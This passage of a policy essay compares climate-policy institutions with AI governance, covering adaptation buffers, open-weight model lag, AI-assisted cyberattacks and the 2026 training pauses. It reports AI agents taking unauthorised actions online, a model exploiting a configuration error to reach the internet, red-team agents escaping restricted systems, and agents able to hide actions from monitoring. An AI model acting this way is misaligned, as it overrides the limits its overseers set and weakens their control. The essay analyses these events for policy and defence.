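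These were opinions about a change the IPCC has never made. Only 20 of its 195 member governments submitted scores, and most of the averages were close to zero. The task group ended in deadlock, according to Bomzan.

The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming is better evidence. In April 2016 the panel agreed to write it, and in October 2018, 30 months later, the panel approved it. The report cites more than 6,000 studies, its writers dealt with about 42,000 review comments, and governments approved the summary line by line. So a report can be produced faster without giving up review or government agreement. This one was quicker because it covered one question. But the extra work probably slowed the main assessment, since IPCC documents list the number of reports, along with the pandemic, among the reasons that cycle took so long.

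The AI Safety Report has about 100 experts, where the IPCC had more than 700 authors, and runs to a few hundred pages. Governments comment on it but don't approve it, so a minister who dislikes a finding can say that their country never agreed to it. It is hard to know how much these differences are due to speed, because AI is a younger field with less to review, and the organisers chose from the start to leave the final text to the experts. Nobody seems to have tested whether a slower version would have been more accurate, and it would have had more time to go out of date.

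Working slowly hasn't guaranteed agreement. The IPCC works by consensus among 195 governments. If each independently had a 99.9% chance of accepting a timetable, all of them would accept it 82% of the time, but at 99% each, that falls to 14%. Real governments negotiate in groups, so the true odds are different, but a few determined objectors can hold up a consensus body however slowly or quickly it works. The Montreal Protocol's members can vote if they fail to reach consensus, which gives objectors a reason to compromise.

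The essay on the OECD's website endorses a division of labour in which a UN body would slowly build agreement among governments, while a smaller group of experts would report on extreme risks more often and pass its findings to the UN. The UN panel and the AI Safety Report now roughly fit this description, though the UN panel reports yearly, much faster than the IPCC.

Of the drawbacks of a faster process, reduced participation seems the hardest to avoid. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". In *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, Merner (2025) suspects some governments of stalling but accepts that others have genuine concerns about capacity. The same concern applies more strongly to AI, because companies in a few rich countries hold most of the expertise and data. A government with two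 officials working on AI could perhaps comment on a long report every few years. If drafts arrived every few months, it would probably have to leave the comments to better-staffed governments, unless someone paid for more officials.

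## Whether the split between mitigation and adaptation works for AI

A government with only a few people working on a risk has to decide whether they should try to prevent it or prepare for it. Climate policy separates mitigation, which reduces the cause of warming (mainly CO2 emissions), from adaptation, which changes society so that a given amount of warming does less harm. The same division is useful for AI when the danger is criminals misusing widely available models, but it works badly for dangers that begin inside AI companies.

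### Why climate policy keeps them apart

If a country that produces 1% of the world's CO2 stopped emitting for ten years, it would avoid about 4.2 billion tonnes. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that means about 0.002°C less warming. The benefit would last for centuries, but most of it would go to people in other countries. If the country built a sea wall instead, one city would get nearly all the benefit, starting when the wall was finished. Mitigation therefore needs international agreements, while a town can often adapt without the agreement of other countries.

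There are exceptions. Closing a coal plant also cleans the local air within days or weeks, and scientists who breed a drought-resistant crop help farmers in many countries.

Neither mitigation nor adaptation is enough alone. The sea will keep rising for centuries even if emissions are cut. Adaptation has what the IPCC calls soft limits, where measures exist but people can't yet get or afford them. It also has hard limits, where nothing people do would prevent intolerable damage, and some coral reefs have already reached one. Mitigation also makes adaptation cheaper, since a city that expects half a metre of sea-level rise needs a much smaller wall than one that expects two metres.

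### Five stages of harm from AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies this division to AI. It traces harm through five stages: a developer creates a capability, users get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Capability-modifying measures, the paper's counterpart to mitigation, act on the first two stages. Adaptation takes the capability and its availability as given, and acts on the other three stages through avoidance, defence and remedy.

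One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The table applies it to an electricity grid.

| Stage | What happens | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can break into control systems | Train the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | The group gets access to it | Release the model in stages, or only to approved customers |
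| Use | The group attacks the grid | Avoidance: prosecute attackers across borders, detect intruders early |
| Initial harm | The power goes off | Defence: find and fix flaws first, share warnings between utilities |
| Impact | Hospitals and water pumps stop working | Remedy: backup generators, rehearsed restarts, compensation |

The last three stages multiply together, so modest measures at each can add up to a lot:

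expected damage = attacks × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 20 attacks a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and $500 million of damage per successful attack give an expected damage of $1 billion a year. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve one of these numbers, the expected damage falls to $125 million. If a new model then doubles both the number of attacks and their chance of success, it rises to $500 million. An average also doesn't show the worst case, such as a month-long blackout in which a generator with three days of fuel is little help.

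Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to supplement limits on capability, which they argue will become less effective, mainly because training gets cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control everyone able to build such a model would have to watch more and more people. Limits on capability also restrict good uses. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, hinders medical students as well as bioterrorists.

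### When the danger is losing control

Adaptation is much harder when people lose control of AI systems. Bernardi and colleagues describe how this could happen without anyone intending harm. Organisations hand decisions to AI, and the work becomes too complicated for people to check, so they use other AI systems to check it, until nobody can effectively oversee important decisions. This is close to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and co-authors fear.

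They suggest measures for each stage. Legislators could forbid the automation of some high-stakes decisions until developers had proved the systems trustworthy, just as new medicines must pass trials. Legislators could also require a person to approve the most serious decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, and protect whistleblowers. If an AI system was already running a company badly, an agency could remove it, much as competition authorities block or undo harmful business decisions.

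These measures are sensible early on, but the later ones depend on people still having the power that the scenario assumes they are losing. A person who approves a thousand AI decisions a day without understanding them is a weak safeguard. An agency that relies on AI for its own investigations might be unable to recognise a harmful system, let alone remove it. Engineers can restart a grid from outside after a blackout, but if a society has handed over its decisions to AI, there is no one outside it to restore human control.

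The line between mitigation and adaptation is also blurred. Bernardi and colleagues count research into making AI systems act as people wish among the defences, but that research changes how developers build the systems, so it could equally count as a capability-modifying measure.

### The adaptation buffer as a test

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, offers a way to judge when adaptation can work. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Few companies can reach the frontier because it stays expensive, but the cost of a fixed capability falls quickly. She thinks something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

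She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough soil, which contains traces of uranium. Trying to keep a fixed AI capability from criminals forever would be similarly intrusive and would still fail.

Toner therefore recommends using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Defenders know during this period what criminals will soon be able to do. A good forecast lets them start even earlier, so adaptation can work if:

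*D* ≤ *F* + *L*

Here *D* is the time needed to build the defences, *F* is the warning time before the capability appears, and *L* is the lag before it spreads. A government can increase *F* by testing models and forecasting better, or *L* by slowing the spread. Toner supports both, provided the slowing is limited and temporary.

### How long the buffer lasts

Open-weight models are the best guide to *L*, because their developers can't control who uses them. Since January 2026 they have lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the length of the lag depends on the method. A criminal without a data centre has to wait longer. Models that fit on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year, according to a 2025 entry in *Open-weight models*, a list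 of Epoch AI's research.

For cyberattacks, the most direct evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025.

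GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these longer tests, GLM-5.2 matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had no staff defending them.

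The lag also varies by task and may not be shrinking steadily. In October, Epoch AI used a different measure and estimated a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks.

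AISI warned that the lag might not hold after Claude Mythos Preview's large jump in ability in April 2026. On one task, open models needed at most about six and a half months to become dangerous. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox security fixes. By the end of October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to do something similar for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The tests differ, so the results don't show that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview, but defenders could no longer assume that only approved customers had the ability.

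### What people can do in that time

Programmers can often write a software fix within days, but getting it onto every machine can take much longer. The programmers behind Brotli, a widely used compression tool, corrected a flaw in its source code in February 2026 without realising that attackers could exploit it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they released no new version until OpenAI reported the danger that autumn.

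Attackers can be much faster. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes attackers exploiting one flaw 20 hours after its disclosure and another in under ten hours. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

Biosecurity rules take even longer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, so that they would notice a customer trying to assemble a dangerous virus. The White House published the rules six months later, and they were due to apply to federally funded researchers from April 2025, 18 months after the executive order. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them.

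With a lag of four to seven months, a rule that takes 18 months needs 11 to 14 months of warning. That much warning is barely achievable, because AI forecasts are most useful over about a year. Governments have had enough warning for known viruses, though. Toner pointed out that OpenAI, in its safety document for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025, said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with such viruses. She concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun.

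Workers have as long to retrain as employers take to reorganise, which could be decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. A short course takes weeks, while a German apprenticeship usually takes two to three and a half years. Workers don't gain time from the wait for an open model, because an employer can replace staff with a closed one as soon as it is good enough.

The table gives approximate times. Those for installing fixes and retraining are judgements, not measurements.

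| Adaptation | Time needed | Likely to finish before the danger spreads? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a fix for a known software flaw | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Install the fix everywhere | Days for a browser, months or years for hospital equipment | Often not |
| Introduce DNA screening rules | About 18 months | Only with about a year's warning |
| Retrain a worker | Weeks to about three years | Depends on how fast employers adopt AI |

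### Dangers that begin at the frontier

The buffer protects people only if the danger comes from a capability spreading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models, so *L* was zero. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. None of those organisations could have prepared by studying a public version of the same model.

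Ordinary security still helps in such cases. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an older and freely available model, to help defend itself. But this was an adaptation to cyberattacks in general, and it might not work against a much stronger system. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument for a similar reason. People have long experience adapting to criminals' new tools, but no experience controlling machines more capable than themselves.

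Theft can also remove the buffer, because a foreign government or criminal gang that steals a frontier model's parameters gets the capability at once.

A longer lag isn't always safer. The Institute for Progress worries that automated AI research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else. A wider gap would give the public more time to prepare for misuse, but also give one company more economic and perhaps political power.

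Faster research could also shorten the buffer. If the frontier advanced twice as fast and open models stayed 8 points behind, the lag would fall from about seven months at the average pace to about three and a half. It would shrink less if the makers of open models couldn't keep up, which is quite possible if they have fewer chips.

### Slowing the frontier to gain time

Toner's test also shows why mitigation and adaptation are hard to separate for AI. Delaying a model's release limits capability, but much of the delay's value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. The 1992 climate convention links the two in a similar way, by calling for governments to stabilise greenhouse gases within a time frame that lets ecosystems adapt naturally.

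Some delays give defenders no extra time. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, and another developer will publish an open-weight equivalent in June.

- If defenders get the company's model in January, they have five months to use it.
- If the company withholds it from everyone until April, they have only two.
- If the company also trains it three months later, they have two months if the open developer works independently, but still five if that developer learns by copying the company's model and so falls behind too.

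In the last case, defenders also gain three months for general improvements such as better backups. Defenders therefore do best when they get early access and everyone else's access is delayed. Anthropic did roughly this when it let partners use Mythos Preview before the public.

The Institute for Progress wants the US government to help stop foreign developers from copying American models without permission, and to tighten controls on chips, partly to gain this kind of time. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is more doubtful about restricting access. He reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries as a sign that they no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from criminals. His doubts are probably justified over several years, but over several months restricted access gives defenders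 a head start. The agencies' advice to prepare is therefore a reason to use the restriction well rather than abandon it.

### Using AI to adapt faster

Defenders can also reduce *D* by using AI themselves. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's engineers credit both a more capable model and their own improved methods for steering it (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). An organisation without such engineers would probably gain less from the same model.

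But a fix can also help attackers. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a fix before the update reaches users, and an AI system can use it to find the flaw. Epoch AI's test with GLM-5.3 used fixes of this kind. Hiding the code offers only partial protection. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build complete attacks from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows without the source code.

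AI has therefore sped up searching for flaws much more than installing fixes. Automatic updates and publishing a correction only when the update is ready would both help. Hospitals and power companies would still need to test updates before installing them, because a faulty update can also shut down equipment.

The gain may be smaller in biology. AI could help design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients. Masks and better ventilation depend less on which virus it is, so governments can prepare them before any AI model creates the danger.

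### The pauses of 2026

AI companies showed in 2026 that they can quickly limit work on their own models. Several of the limits applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards success.

| Company | What it stopped | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
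| Anthropic | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | From November, until at least January | At least six weeks |

OpenAI paused some AI training in August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic also paused some training, and its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives the length of the pause. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links Anthropic's pause to unauthorised actions its agents had taken on the internet during tests. Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safeguards worked as intended, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude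 took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

OpenAI's September pause was the fastest to start. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. By the company's count, the pause began 11 days before training resumed on 1 October, so it started the same day as the incident.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems. Some reached the internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found, including the flaw in Brotli. OpenAI was limiting capability in order to adapt, and using AI to adapt faster, so the episode fits poorly into a strict division between mitigation and adaptation.

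Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident prompted it. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Amodei said the company had moved staff to safety and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. He said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic also suspended the public release of new frontier models.

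In climate policy, mitigation involves millions of owners of cars, boilers and power plants, while a city can adapt by building a sea wall on its own. AI is almost the reverse, because a few companies can stop frontier work within a day, while adaptation involves every hospital, bank and water company with a computer network. Limiting AI capabilities is therefore more practical than the comparison with climate might suggest, at least while so few companies can build frontier models.

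But the pauses are weak evidence about what a lasting limit would achieve. The companies chose what to stop and when to restart, and the pauses didn't bind their rivals. Outsiders also had trouble checking the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but both organisations said they hadn't verified this, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

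The pauses were also short. Eleven days is about a tenth of a four-month buffer, and six weeks is about a third. The pauses gave the companies time to secure their own systems but little time for anyone else to prepare.

### Whether preparing encourages recklessness

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when something protects you from the consequences. Climate campaigners long worried that talk of adaptation would create this hazard by making governments less willing to cut emissions. In 1992 Al Gore, then a US senator, called faith in adaptation a kind of laziness. By 2008 he had changed his mind, telling the Economist that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help.

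The same worry applies to AI. A company that wants to release a dangerous model could say that society will adapt, and leave hospitals and utilities to pay for the adaptation. The incentive to do this is probably stronger than in climate policy, because an AI company can earn a lot by releasing first.

Bernardi and colleagues reply that people will need to adapt even if developers are careful, because capabilities spread and safeguards fail. Toner adds that a buffer is no reason to relax, since using it well would take several large, urgent projects. Refusing to prepare wouldn't stop capabilities from spreading, and most victims of an attack would have had no say in releasing the model.

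Restrictions can also create a moral hazard. If a hospital hears that only approved customers can use the best hacking model, it may put off replacing its old computers, and then find six months later that an open-weight model can hack just as well.

The reply is convincing for software, where defenders can measure their progress, but much less so for loss of control, where nobody knows what successful adaptation would look like. Governments could reduce the hazard by making companies show that defences are in place before they release a model. If a model is good at hacking, the company might have to give defenders access first and wait until they have fixed an agreed share of the serious flaws it finds. Governments could also make the company pay for some of the repairs, so that it can't treat other people's preparations as free.
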